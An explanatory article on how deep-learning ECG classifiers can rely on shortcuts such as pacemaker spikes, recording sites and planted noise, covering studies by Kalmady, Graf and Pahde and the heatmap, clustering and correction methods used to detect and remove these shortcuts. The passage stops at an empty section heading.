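# Shortcuts and confounders in deep-learning models of the electrocardiogram

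## How an ECG network can reach the right answer from the wrong signal

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph of the heart's electrical activity, recorded through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, rhythm disturbances and thickened heart muscle. Researchers have also trained deep neural networks on ECGs. These layered statistical models learn from labelled examples, and some detect conditions that a cardiologist cannot see on the tracing. But part of their accuracy can come from something other than the disease, such as a mark left by treatment, the behaviour of the recording machine or the patient's age. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A network that depends on one can perform well in the study that introduces it but poorly in the clinic.

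### What the ECG records

A standard recording uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest, from which the machine derives twelve leads. Each lead is a voltage difference between two points, so it shows the same electrical event from a different angle. Lead I is the left-arm voltage minus the right-arm voltage, and lead II is the left-leg voltage minus the right-arm voltage. The chest leads, V1 to V6, compare each chest electrode with the average of the two arms and the left leg. All six limb leads come from the same three electrodes, so any two of them determine the other four. For example, lead III is lead II minus lead I. A network can therefore often get the same information from several leads.

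Each heartbeat produces a P wave, a QRS complex and a T wave. The P wave appears when the upper chambers (the atria) discharge electrically, just before they contract. The QRS complex, a sharp spike with a small dip on either side, marks the discharge of the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. The T wave marks their recovery. According to *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification*, a P wave is usually below 0.3 millivolts, while the QRS complex sometimes reaches 2 or 3.

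For many years, ECG machines have interpreted tracings by computer, using rules that people wrote. For instance, the software reports first-degree heart block if the interval from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex exceeds 200 milliseconds. Sau and Ng (2023) explain in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* that a deep network instead takes in the whole tracing and derives its own criteria from thousands of examples.

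### What the network takes in and puts out

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) trained typical ECG networks in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*. The input is 2.5 seconds of ECG at 100 samples per second in twelve leads, or 3,000 numbers. Small filters slide along the time axis and respond to local patterns, later layers combine those responses, and the last layer gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of 23 diagnoses. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error that, for each diagnosis, equals −[y log p + (1−y) log(1−p)], where y is the label (1 if a cardiologist recorded the diagnosis, 0 if not) and p is the score. Because the formula contains nothing about the heart, training can use any feature of the input that lowers the error.

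Just before it computes its final scores, the network represents the ECG as a list of numbers called an embedding, often about a thousand numbers long. Developers of foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very many ECGs, reuse the same embeddings for many tasks, so any information in an embedding is available to all of those tasks.

Much of the research in this field uses PTB-XL, a public German collection. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes its 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients, though later versions have slightly fewer. Machines from one manufacturer, Schiller, made the recordings between 1989 and 1996, and up to two cardiologists annotated each one, choosing from 71 possible statements. The collection also records age, sex, recording site, device, several kinds of noise and the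 presence of a pacemaker, which makes it unusually useful for finding shortcuts. Its standard test set is less useful for this because the curators divided the collection into ten parts with similar mixes of diagnosis, age and sex, so a model trained on some parts is tested on recordings from the same sites and machines.

Networks have predicted age, sex, anaemia, diabetes and liver cirrhosis from the ECG. They can also identify people who have a weakly pumping heart but no symptoms. The first randomised trial of an ECG network tested this use in 22,641 patients of 120 primary care teams and finished in 2021. Teams with the network diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care, without ordering significantly more heart ultrasound scans. In July 2023, Sau and Ng still judged such networks not ready for clinical use, and pointed out that nobody had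 shown better outcomes for patients.

Shortcuts are also hardest to notice in these less obvious uses. A cardiologist can compare a network's diagnosis of a rhythm disorder with the tracing, even if the network reached it for a bad reason, but cannot do this for cirrhosis.

### Shortcuts and confounders

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many scattered failures of neural networks under the name "shortcut learning". They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked,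 since the moons were smaller. When the test pictures share the arrangement of the training pictures, a high score cannot show which of these rules the network has learned.

For the ECG, a shortcut is better defined broadly, as a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not the disease process the developers want the model to detect. Geirhos and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Some shortcuts keep working across hospitals, and the narrower definition would miss them.

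A confounder is a variable, such as age or recording site, that is related to both the ECG signal and the label and so makes the two look directly related. Suppose a researcher pools recordings from a heart hospital and a general clinic that use different ECG machines. The recording site is the confounder. The shortcut is the trace that the heart hospital's machine leaves in the voltages. A network that detects this trace can predict heart disease fairly well, because the disease is more common among the hospital's patients.

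Shortcuts vary in how much they have to do with the patient, and some are artefacts without medical meaning. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) mentions pen marks on photographs of skin lesions. The ECG equivalents include hum from the mains and the filtering used by a particular machine. Removing these artefacts doesn't deprive a model of any useful information.

A network can also learn to detect signs of treatment instead of the disease itself. Doctors often put a drain in the chest of a patient with a collapsed lung, and the drain shows on the radiograph. A network that detects drains will flag patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and it will do worst on the untreated patients who need it. The same paper reported that performance on two large public collections of chest radiographs dropped when images with drains were excluded. The closest ECG equivalent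 is the pacing spike, a brief, sharp deflection caused by an implanted pacemaker's impulse.

Age, sex and general ill health are harder to classify as shortcuts because they affect the heart's own signal. Most heart disease becomes more common with age, so a network that estimates age will predict disease in almost any population. Doctors also take age into account, but they already know the patient's age, so a score that mostly reflects it adds little, even though it looks like a finding about the heart.

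### Why a good score is not enough

Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Sau and Ng cite an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting a weakly pumping heart.

An AUROC can be high for the wrong reason, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed with chest radiographs in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The researchers pooled the two collections and ranked the images by hospital alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.861. According to the published counts, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and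 about 80% of the non-cases from the NIH, so ranking by hospital puts the case first in roughly 73% of random pairs. In another 25% or so, both images come from the same hospital, and each of these ties counts as half correct, which brings the total to about 0.86.

Their neural network, after training on the pooled images, scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. In external validation, which means testing on data from hospitals or studies that supplied none of the training data, it scored 0.815 at Indiana University. In subgroup testing, the researcher computes the score separately within each group, in this case each hospital, so that differences between the groups can no longer help. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled score was higher than both because it also counted pairs of images from different hospitals, where recognising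 the hospital helps a lot.

Neither subgroup testing nor external validation is sufficient alone. Subgroup testing needs a record of the variable in question, and many collections have no field for the machine or the site. External validation misses a shortcut that also exists in the new hospital. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on COVID-19 images from publications and websites together with COVID-free images from a single American hospital, a combination that many groups had used. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from hospitals in one Spanish region. The researchers did not attribute all of the remaining performance to signs of the disease, because networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both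 collections, and either could have helped them predict the diagnosis in both.

### Present, decodable, relied on

The claim that an ECG contains information about the machine that recorded it needs different evidence from the claim that a diagnostic network uses that information.

A researcher can show that a feature is present in the ECG without a neural network by measuring it directly, for example by comparing the high-frequency content of recordings from two machines.

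Information is decodable if a separate classifier can predict it from the ECG or from a network's embedding, as measured by accuracy on patients outside the classifier's training data. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH radiographs and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. High accuracy proves that the information is present, but low accuracy is only weak evidence that it is absent, since a better classifier might succeed. Even near-perfect accuracy doesn't show whether a network trained to detect pneumonia uses the hospital system.

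A diagnostic model relies on a feature if changing the feature, or its link to the label, changes the model's decisions. The direct way to test this is to intervene. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small letters that mark left and right on a radiograph between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. A marker in the style common among the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This control was needed because any cut-and-paste edit might disturb a network.

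Zech and colleagues instead varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew new training sets from the two hospitals, some with equal pneumonia rates and others with a rate about ten times higher at one hospital. Networks trained on the unequal sets scored higher on new images from the same hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. With equal rates, the internal and external scores did not differ significantly. Since only the rates differed, this is strong evidence that networks of this kind use the hospital when it helps predict the label. It is weaker evidence about any particular trained network, because each training set produced a new one.

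Some methods fall between decoding and intervention. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues used one such method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They trained a simple classifier to find a concept, such as a wide QRS complex, in one of the network's hidden layers, and continued only if its accuracy exceeded 70%. They then calculated whether a small step in the direction of that concept would raise or lower the score for a diagnosis. This goes beyond decoding because it links the concept to the diagnosis, but the step is in the hidden layer rather than in the ECG.

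### How a heatmap assigns importance

A heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, marks the parts of an ECG that most influenced a network's output. The algorithm that computes it is called an attribution method. ECG researchers use Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) most often, followed by plain gradient saliency.

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. For each voltage sample x, the computer calculates how much a tiny change in x would change the diagnosis score s, then plots the size of that slope, |∂s/∂x|. Samples with a steep slope appear bright.

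Grad-CAM uses a layer of filters deep in the network, usually the last. Each filter responds more strongly at some moments of the recording than at others. Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the network's score is to each filter's response and averages this over time to get one weight per filter. It then adds up the weighted responses, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the length of the ECG. The resulting map is coarse in time, and it cannot single out one lead if the network's first layer mixes all twelve, as is common.

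Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output score among the input voltage samples. It starts at the output neuron and distributes the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every voltage sample has a share. The total stays approximately constant from layer to layer.

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the network's output is to each part of the ECG, whereas LRP measures how much each part contributed to that output. A tall wave that has already pushed the network close to its maximum response can therefore have a large LRP share and almost no gradient. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues obtained qualitatively different maps when they applied four methods to the same trained network, and the choice of method is unsettled enough that one ECG study tested twelve.

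Heatmaps helped in the COVID-19 case because they frequently highlighted the left and right markers, which gave DeGrave and colleagues the idea for the swap. However, a marker near the edge of a radiograph is easy to recognize as a wrong signal because it clearly isn't part of the lung. Sau and Ng regard heatmaps as better at exposing a wrong focus than at explaining a decision. On an ECG, the wrong signal often lies in the same place as the right one. In left bundle branch block, a conduction fault, the main finding is a QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds, and Wagner, Mehari and colleagues found it difficult to judge from a heatmap whether the network had used that width. A highlighted QRS complex could equally mean that the network measured its width or that it estimated the patient's age from its shape.

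## Pacemaker spikes

A pacemaker is an implanted device that makes the heart beat by sending it small electrical impulses through a wire. Doctors implant one when the heart's own impulses come too slowly or fail to reach the ventricles. Each pacemaker impulse leaves a pacing spike on the ECG, a thin vertical line just before the wave it triggers. The spike is a sign of treatment, like a chest drain on a radiograph.

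### What pacing changes on the ECG

Graf, Hempel and colleagues explain in *Influence of Pacemaker Artifacts on Deep Neural Networks for ECG Classification* (2025) that modern pacemakers deliver short, low-voltage impulses, and that a low sampling rate or heavy filtering can hide the resulting spikes. At 100 samples per second, samples are 10 milliseconds apart, and most of a brief impulse can fall between them.

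Pacing also changes the QRS complex. In a normal heartbeat, fast conduction fibres carry the signal to both ventricles almost at once, which makes the QRS complex narrow. A conventional pacemaker stimulates the heart muscle directly, so the signal spreads slowly from cell to cell. Arnold, Howard and colleagues (2020) write in *Discriminating electrocardiographic responses to His-bundle pacing using machine learning* that pacing at the tip of the right ventricle produces a broad QRS complex resembling left bundle branch block. Computer software can misclassify it as a real bundle branch block or a heart attack.

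A network can recognise a pacemaker from the spike or from the shape of the beat that follows, so deleting the spikes from a recording would not hide the device.

### Why a device predicts a diagnosis

The link is most direct in atrioventricular (AV) block, in which signals from the atria reach the ventricles late or not at all. Severe AV block is one of the main reasons for implanting a pacemaker. Patients with ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm that starts in the ventricles, often receive an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), which can stop the rhythm with a shock and also pace the heart.

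In heart failure, doctors sometimes use pacing to make the ventricles contract together. This was the reason for pacing in 31 of the 76 patients whom Arnold and colleagues studied. Implanted devices are common enough in late-stage heart failure that *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* includes a separate test that excludes patients with devices, to check that its radiograph model was not relying on the devices.

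Pacemakers also predict atrial fibrillation, a disorganised rhythm of the atria. Graf and colleagues cite estimates that at least 5% of patients develop it each year after implantation, mainly because they are old and have other heart disease. Age and illness therefore confound the association between pacemakers and atrial fibrillation.

### Removing patients with devices from the test set

Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, trained one network to predict 15 heart conditions from the ECG, age and sex. They used 1,605,268 ECGs from 244,077 patients in Alberta, Canada. They report 14 hospitals in the methods section but 84 emergency departments or hospitals in the abstract. They set aside 97,631 patients for testing and used only the first ECG from each visit or hospital stay.

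The labels were the diagnosis codes for the whole visit or stay, and an ECG counted as positive for a condition if that condition's code appeared anywhere among up to 25 diagnoses. Someone who received a pacemaker for AV block years ago may still have the code, but a paced beat now follows each P wave, so the block no longer shows on the ECG and the pacing is the best clue to the label.

The researchers repeated the test after removing the 1,467 patients (1.5% of the test group) who had a pacemaker, an ICD or a ventricular assist device, which is a pump that supports a failing heart. The average AUROC over the 15 conditions fell by only 0.0025. It fell more for ventricular tachycardia, from 0.844 to about 0.812, and for AV block, from 0.901 to about 0.885.

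These falls barely show in the average because it weights all 15 conditions equally. A fall of 0.0025 in the average is a total fall of about 0.04 across the conditions. Ventricular tachycardia and AV block together lost 0.048, so the other 13 must have gained slightly in total when the patients with devices were removed from the test set.

A small number of patients can have a large effect on the AUROC for a rare condition. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of people with ventricular tachycardia had a device, compared with 1% of everyone else, and that the network ranked every paced ECG above every unpaced one. In 19.8% of the pairs of one case and one non-case, only the case would be paced, and the network would rank all of these pairs correctly. In 79.2% of pairs neither would be paced, and with an AUROC of 0.812 the network would rank 81.2% of them correctly. Together, these pairs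 give an overall AUROC of about 0.84, close to the network's score before the exclusion.

A given number of paced ECGs matters less for a common condition than for a rare one. The test set had 1,793 recordings labelled with ventricular tachycardia and 27,820 labelled with heart failure, so 300 paced ECGs would make up a sixth of the ventricular tachycardia recordings but about 1% of the heart failure recordings. Kalmady and colleagues reported significant falls only for ventricular tachycardia and AV block, but this does not rule out a similar shortcut for heart failure.

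The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged patients really have the condition, fell by about a sixth for ventricular tachycardia and a seventh for AV block. Part of the drop was automatic, because the exclusion made both conditions rarer and this measure falls when a condition becomes rarer.

Kalmady and colleagues concluded that the network was robust to pacing, and noted that it performed even better with the paced ECGs included. A shortcut would also produce a better score with paced patients. However, patients with devices often have more advanced disease, which may be easier to detect from other parts of the tracing, so excluding them also removes easy cases. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A stronger test would add or delete pacing on the same ECG and measure the change in the network's output. Researchers have run this kind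 of test with artificial noise planted in one lead, but the pacemaker example accompanying that experiment comes from chest radiographs.

### What holding out a hospital can miss

Kalmady and colleagues also tested whether the network depended on the hospital. For each of the two largest hospitals, they trained on the ECGs from all the other hospitals and tested on that one. They excluded patients who had been admitted to both the training and testing hospitals. Compared with the main test, the average AUROC was 1.38 points higher at one hospital and 1.34 points lower at the other.

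This is good evidence that the average performance did not depend on recognising a particular hospital. It does little to rule out reliance on pacemakers. Doctors implant them for the same reasons at every hospital, so a network that relies on pacing would do equally well at a new one. All the ECG machines came from one manufacturer, Philips, and all the hospitals belonged to one health system. The researchers acknowledged that this kind of test can miss biases within a single system, but they could not find an outside collection with the same 15 labels.

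### Is the spike a legitimate clue?

It can be reasonable to let a network use the spike, since it gives true information about the patient's history that a cardiologist would use too. If an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency department without medical records, a paced ECG suggests a past rhythm or conduction problem. The spike would also help a researcher sort a large archive of old ECGs by likely diagnosis.

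The spike does not help find undiagnosed disease, because patients with pacemakers have already seen a cardiologist. A network that flags them raises its AUROC without finding anyone new. Training on paced patients could also make a network worse at recognising early disease, because it can reduce its error by using the spike instead of learning subtler signs. Kalmady and colleagues did not report a comparison with a network trained only on unpaced patients, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

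Kalmady and colleagues suggest using their models for early screening, and for that purpose the AUROC of about 0.81 for ventricular tachycardia is more relevant than 0.84. Even 0.81 may overstate screening performance, since patients without a device may also have been diagnosed already.

### When pacing hides the disease

Pacing can also make a network miss disease. Graf and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had trained on 2,322,513 Brazilian ECGs. The network detects six conditions, including AV block, but Graf and colleagues analysed only atrial fibrillation.

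The test data came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records. The researchers formed four groups of 541 ECGs, one for each combination of with or without atrial fibrillation and with or without a pacemaker. They matched each ECG with atrial fibrillation to a control from a patient of the same sex, similar age and the same pacemaker status. They left out patients with ICDs.

The AUROC was 0.850 without pacemakers and 0.770 with them. The network found 341 of the 541 cases of atrial fibrillation in unpaced patients, a sensitivity of 63%, but only 229 of 541 in paced patients, or 42%. If the recordings are independent, this difference is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the network correctly clears, was similar, at 95.0% without pacemakers and 95.7% with them.

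The network raised about 23 false alarms among the paced controls, compared with about 27 among the unpaced controls. If it had used the pacemaker as a sign of atrial fibrillation, it would have raised more among the paced controls. The more likely problem is that pacing hides the irregular heartbeat that atrial fibrillation normally causes, because a pacemaker can keep the ventricles beating steadily even while the atria fibrillate.

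Graf and colleagues suggest that the network's training data may also have included few paced ECGs, because pacemakers are less common in Brazil. Their labels add some uncertainty, because a pacemaker code does not prove that the device was pacing during the recording, and a patient with chronic atrial fibrillation may have had a different rhythm then.

### Leaving paced patients out of a study

Many developers avoid these problems by excluding paced patients, which can make the reported accuracy higher or lower than it would be in ordinary use. The exclusion lowered the scores in Alberta because pacing helped predict the labels, but it probably raises them in studies of atrial fibrillation.

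Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, tested a network on 1,039 recordings from a Finnish hospital, each lasting 24 to 48 hours. It found all 142 recordings that contained atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter and raised false alarms in 11 of the other 897, a specificity of 98.8%. The researchers had excluded 24 recordings from patients with pacemakers. They warn that pacing often causes false alarms in clinical practice, so the specificity may be lower in a population that included everyone.

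The published numbers put limits on this effect. If none of the 24 excluded patients had atrial fibrillation and the network had raised a false alarm for all of them, the false-alarm rate would have tripled from 1.2% to 3.8%. If all 24 had atrial fibrillation and the network had missed every one, the sensitivity would have fallen from 100% to 85.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but the results of Graf and colleagues suggest that missed cases are at least as much of a concern as false alarms.

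Excluding paced patients makes particular sense for a network that relies on the timing of heartbeats. The network in *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening* detects irregular intervals between beats. Its developers excluded paced rhythms from training and validation because a pacemaker can regulate those intervals, and they accept that this limits the network's use in paced patients.

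The same practice affects networks that detect a weakly pumping heart. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested one such network on 13,960 patients at four American sites and reported an AUROC of 0.92. Its developers had excluded paced ECGs from the training data, so the researchers excluded them from the validation as well.

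If the exclusion caught every paced ECG, the network could not have learned pacing as a shortcut, and pacing cannot have raised its accuracy of 0.92. Because of the exclusion, however, that accuracy does not apply to paced patients, many of whom have weak hearts. The test still included people with diagnosed disease, since 24% of the patients already had a recorded history of heart failure.

Excluding paced patients is therefore most informative as an audit when researchers report results both with and without them, as Kalmady and colleagues did. If a study leaves out paced patients entirely, readers cannot tell how much they would have changed the results.

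### Heatmaps of paced ECGs

No published heatmap appears to show a network using the pacing spike to diagnose a disease. The closest example is in *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), where layer-wise relevance propagation marked the spikes before each QRS complex. In that example the network was identifying an active pacemaker, so the spike was the correct signal. The heatmap does show that a network can detect spikes in recordings sampled at only 100 Hz, and that this attribution method can reveal that it is using them.

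Kalmady and colleagues published Grad-CAM heatmaps of their network, each from a single representative patient. The map for ventricular tachycardia highlighted the abnormal beats, and the map for AV block highlighted the P waves. Both maps look medically sensible, but no one could have predicted from them that the scores for these two conditions would fall most when patients with devices were removed. A map from a patient whose abnormal rhythm is visible on the ECG cannot show how the network reached its answer for a patient with a pacemaker.

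Even on a paced ECG, Grad-CAM would have difficulty separating the pacemaker spike from the QRS complex. Its maps are coarse in time and the spike comes immediately before the QRS complex, so the map for a network that used only the spike could appear to highlight the QRS complex.

Graf and colleagues computed heatmaps for paced patients using integrated gradients. This method changes a neutral signal into the real ECG in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way, giving each voltage sample a positive value if it favours the diagnosis and a negative value if it counts against it. The researchers averaged these values over many recordings and divided each beat into the P wave, QRS complex, ST segment and T wave. Lead V1 was the most influential in patients with and without pacemakers.

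They also compared the cases that the network found with those it missed. In paced patients, the total relevance in V1 was 71% lower in the missed cases, but the relevance of the P-wave segment was only 31% lower. They concluded that this segment was particularly important when the network wrongly ruled out atrial fibrillation. The analysis had no separate category for the spike and would have counted it with a neighbouring wave, so it cannot show whether the spike itself influenced the network.

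Arnold and colleagues trained a network to tell from a paced beat whether the impulse had activated the heart's conduction fibres, the nearby muscle or both. Because the size of the spike can be related to the answer, they cut the spike out of every beat before training. The network classified 75% of the test beats correctly. When it was right, its saliency maps tended to highlight the features that experts use, such as the flat stretch before the QRS complex when only the conduction fibres respond. Such maps cannot show whether a network uses the spike, but removing the spike had already ruled that out.

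## Noise planted in one lead

The pacemaker studies compared patients with and without devices, and these groups differ in many other ways. Adding a shortcut deliberately avoids this problem, because the same recording can be compared with and without it. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) added artificial noise to PTB-XL, trained a network on the altered dataset, and tested whether heatmap-based methods would find the noise.

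### The planted shortcut

They chose left ventricular hypertrophy (LVH), a thickening of the muscle of the heart's main pumping chamber that often makes the QRS complexes taller. In half of the recordings labeled with LVH, they inserted a constant high value, which they call static noise, into the first second of lead II. They did this for no other diagnosis. They then trained an XResNet1d50, a 50-layer network adapted from image recognition, to predict 23 diagnoses, using 80% of the recordings for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

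To test whether the network relied on the noise, they ran it on the test recordings once unaltered and once with the noise added to every recording. The false-positive rate for LVH, the share of people without LVH whom the network classified as having it, was 0.00 on the original recordings and 0.43 on the noisy ones. Since the two sets differed only in the added noise, the network relied on it.

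Overall accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. As with the average AUROC in Alberta, a large change in one diagnosis barely affects the overall figure. If the accuracy is averaged over all 23 diagnoses, a rise of 43 percentage points in the error rate for one of them would lower it by about 0.43/23, or 0.02, which matches the drop.

### Grouping recordings by their heatmaps

A heatmap explains a network's decision on one recording, so spectral relevance analysis compares the heatmaps of many recordings to find patterns. The underlying assumption is that if the network uses a shortcut for some recordings, their heatmaps will resemble one another and differ from the rest.

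The researcher computes an LRP heatmap for every recording with one diagnosis, then measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps. Pahde and colleagues used the cosine distance, 1 − (a·b)/(|a||b|), where a and b are the two heatmaps written as lists of numbers. This distance is 0 when two heatmaps have the same pattern, even if one is stronger. A clustering algorithm then groups similar heatmaps, and a person inspects the groups, especially any that lie far from the others. The analysis must stay within one diagnosis because the groups might otherwise just reproduce the diagnoses.

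The method revealed that an image network was using photographers' watermarks to recognise horses. It works best when the artefact is always in the same place. In photographs of skin lesions, Pahde and colleagues used it to find the black circle that a microscope leaves around the image, but photographs containing a ruler were scattered across the map because the rulers varied too much.

Most ECG features would cause the same difficulty. Heartbeats start at different moments in different recordings, so two heatmaps that both highlight the QRS complex may not overlap. But the planted noise always occupied the same second of the same lead, so clustering the heatmaps should have worked well for it. The published ECG results don't include this search and begin instead with a version that uses scores from inside the network.

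### Grouping recordings by the network's internal scores

LRP passes through every layer on its way back to the input, so it also gives each filter in a hidden layer a share of the score. Pahde and colleagues kept only each filter's largest share over the recording. This discards the timing and leaves one number per filter, which describes how much the network used that filter for that patient. They clustered the patients' lists of numbers in the same way as heatmaps, using the last layer of filters and only recordings labelled LVH.

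The recordings with planted noise formed a coherent group, but not an outlier. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the noise was too common for the group to stand out, since half of the LVH recordings contained it. The network routinely used the noise to diagnose LVH, so someone who inspected only the unusual groups at the edge of the map could have missed this shortcut.

### Comparing the network's features

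The internal scores form a table with one row per recording and one column per filter. The previous search compared rows, but Pahde and colleagues also compared columns, treating two filters as similar if the network used them for the same recordings. They plotted the filters on a two-dimensional map and looked for any that stood apart.

Filters have no labels, so the researchers interpreted each one by looking at the recordings where it contributed most to the diagnosis. One outlying group, including filters 125 and 180, clearly responded to the noise in lead II.

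The paper's main text and appendix are slightly inconsistent about this result. The main text lists the ECG noise among the dominant shortcuts that may not show up clearly as outlying features. The appendix reports that the affected recordings did not stand out but the filters did. The appendix is probably more reliable here, because it is more specific and describes the ECG experiment itself.

### Prototype analysis

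Searching for outliers fails when a shortcut is common. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) introduced prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method that describes all of a network's recurring ways of reaching a diagnosis, whether common or rare.

PCX starts from the same lists of internal scores and models them as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds:

p(v) = Σᵢ wᵢ N(v; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here v is the list for one recording, N is the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, μᵢ and Σᵢ are the centre and spread of cloud i, and wᵢ is that cloud's share of the recordings. The researcher chooses the number of clouds. Each centre is a prototype, and the researcher examines the recordings that represent it and the filters that contribute most to it.

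In the LVH recordings, one prototype had high scores for filters 125 and 180, and its representative recordings showed the noise. It covered 50% of the test recordings with LVH, the same proportion in which the researchers had planted noise. PCX could reveal such a common shortcut because it does not require shortcuts to be rare.

PCX did less well in two other tests in the same paper. In chest radiographs, where pacemakers occurred naturally and were more common among patients with enlarged hearts, both clustering searches found the pacemaker, but no PCX prototype clearly corresponded to it. In a network that read images of the digestive tract, a planted timestamp raised the false-positive rate from 0.01 to 0.70, a stronger effect than the ECG noise had. PCX did not isolate the timestamp, and its prototypes mostly showed medically relevant features. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the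 choice of search matters, but that choice is difficult for an auditor who does not know what kind of shortcut to expect.

### Finding the affected recordings

After a search has found a few suspicious recordings, Pahde and colleagues look for the rest by training a simple classifier, as in TCAV, on the activations (the filters' responses) in one hidden layer. The classifier learns to separate the known examples from other recordings, and its weights define a direction h. The researchers score every other recording by h·a, where a is its activations. A person then checks the recordings with the highest scores, corrects their labels and retrains the classifier.

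They published retrieval results only for images, not for the ECG noise, even though they knew exactly which recordings contained it. For pacemakers on chest radiographs, the AUROC was 0.98 when the classifier used the tenth filter layer of one network but only 0.70 with the fourth. The best layer depended on the artefact, so users need some labelled examples to judge how well the method is working.

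### Unlearning the noise

Pahde and colleagues did publish ECG results for removing the shortcut. They compared three approaches:

- Right for the right reasons (RRR) continues the training with a penalty on the gradient inside a mask that marks the artefact. The network learns not to let its output depend on that part of the input.
- RR-ClArC also continues the training, but penalises the gradient along the direction h in the hidden layer. It needs no mask, only labels that state which recordings contain the artefact.
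- P-ClArC does no further training. Whenever the network reads an ECG, it subtracts the part of the activations that lies along h. A reactive version does this only under certain conditions, for instance when the recording seems to contain the artefact.

All the corrected networks kept an accuracy of 0.96 and an LVH false-positive rate of 0.00 on the original test recordings. With noise added to every test recording, their results differed a lot.

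| Network | False-positive rate for LVH, noise added | Share of LRP relevance in the first second | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| RRR | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| P-ClArC, both versions | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

P-ClArC almost eliminated the false alarms. RRR removed only about a quarter of them, even though it used a mask showing the noise's true position, which an auditor would not normally have.

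The heatmap measure did not follow the network's behaviour closely. After RRR, the noise caused fewer false alarms, yet a larger share of the network's LRP relevance fell in the first second. After P-ClArC, the network hardly responded to the noise, but 28% of the relevance still fell there. Some of that relevance is legitimate, since the measurement covered the whole second, which also contains heartbeats. If the network used all ten seconds equally, about 10% would fall there.

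TCAV did even worse. Its score is the share of noisy recordings in which a small step in the direction of the noise would raise the network's output, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. Adding noise to the recordings made the uncorrected network give false alarms in 43% of people without LVH, but its score was only 0.06 away from 0.5, which would suggest that it hardly used the noise. The corrected networks that relied least on the noise had scores slightly further from 0.5. In this experiment, adding the noise and counting the changed decisions was much more informative than either explanation score.

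It is also unclear whether the corrections made the networks worse at detecting LVH, because Pahde and colleagues did not report how many true cases each network found. The average accuracy over 23 diagnoses would barely show a loss. If 10% of recordings had LVH and a network missed all of them, this average would fall by less than half a percentage point. Subtracting a direction can remove useful features along with the artefact, an effect the researchers call collateral damage. In one of their skin-lesion networks, P-ClArC reduced the accuracy on clean photographs from 0.85 to 0.42.

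### Why this was a favourable test

The researchers knew that the noise lay within a single second of a single lead, had the same form every time, and occurred with only one diagnosis. They could therefore look straight at the LVH recordings and recognise the right cluster when they saw it. An auditor of a real network would have to repeat the searches for every diagnosis, and perhaps for several layers, without knowing whether there was anything to find.

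A person also had to judge whether each group reflected a shortcut. This was easy here because a voltage held high for a second clearly does not come from the heart. It would be much harder if a group consisted of ordinary-looking heartbeats from older patients, or if the shortcut were spread over the whole tracing. Pahde and colleagues point out that an unusual group may reflect valid medical reasoning that the network rarely needs, so experts have to decide which groups are a problem.

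The ECG experiment had no comparison with a network trained on the unaltered recordings. The researchers did search networks trained on their unaltered image collections, and found rulers, plasters and skin markers that nobody had planted. Without the same search on PTB-XL, we cannot tell how many harmless clusters an ECG auditor would have to examine, or whether the methods would find a natural shortcut in the collection.

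### Planted artefacts without a known cause

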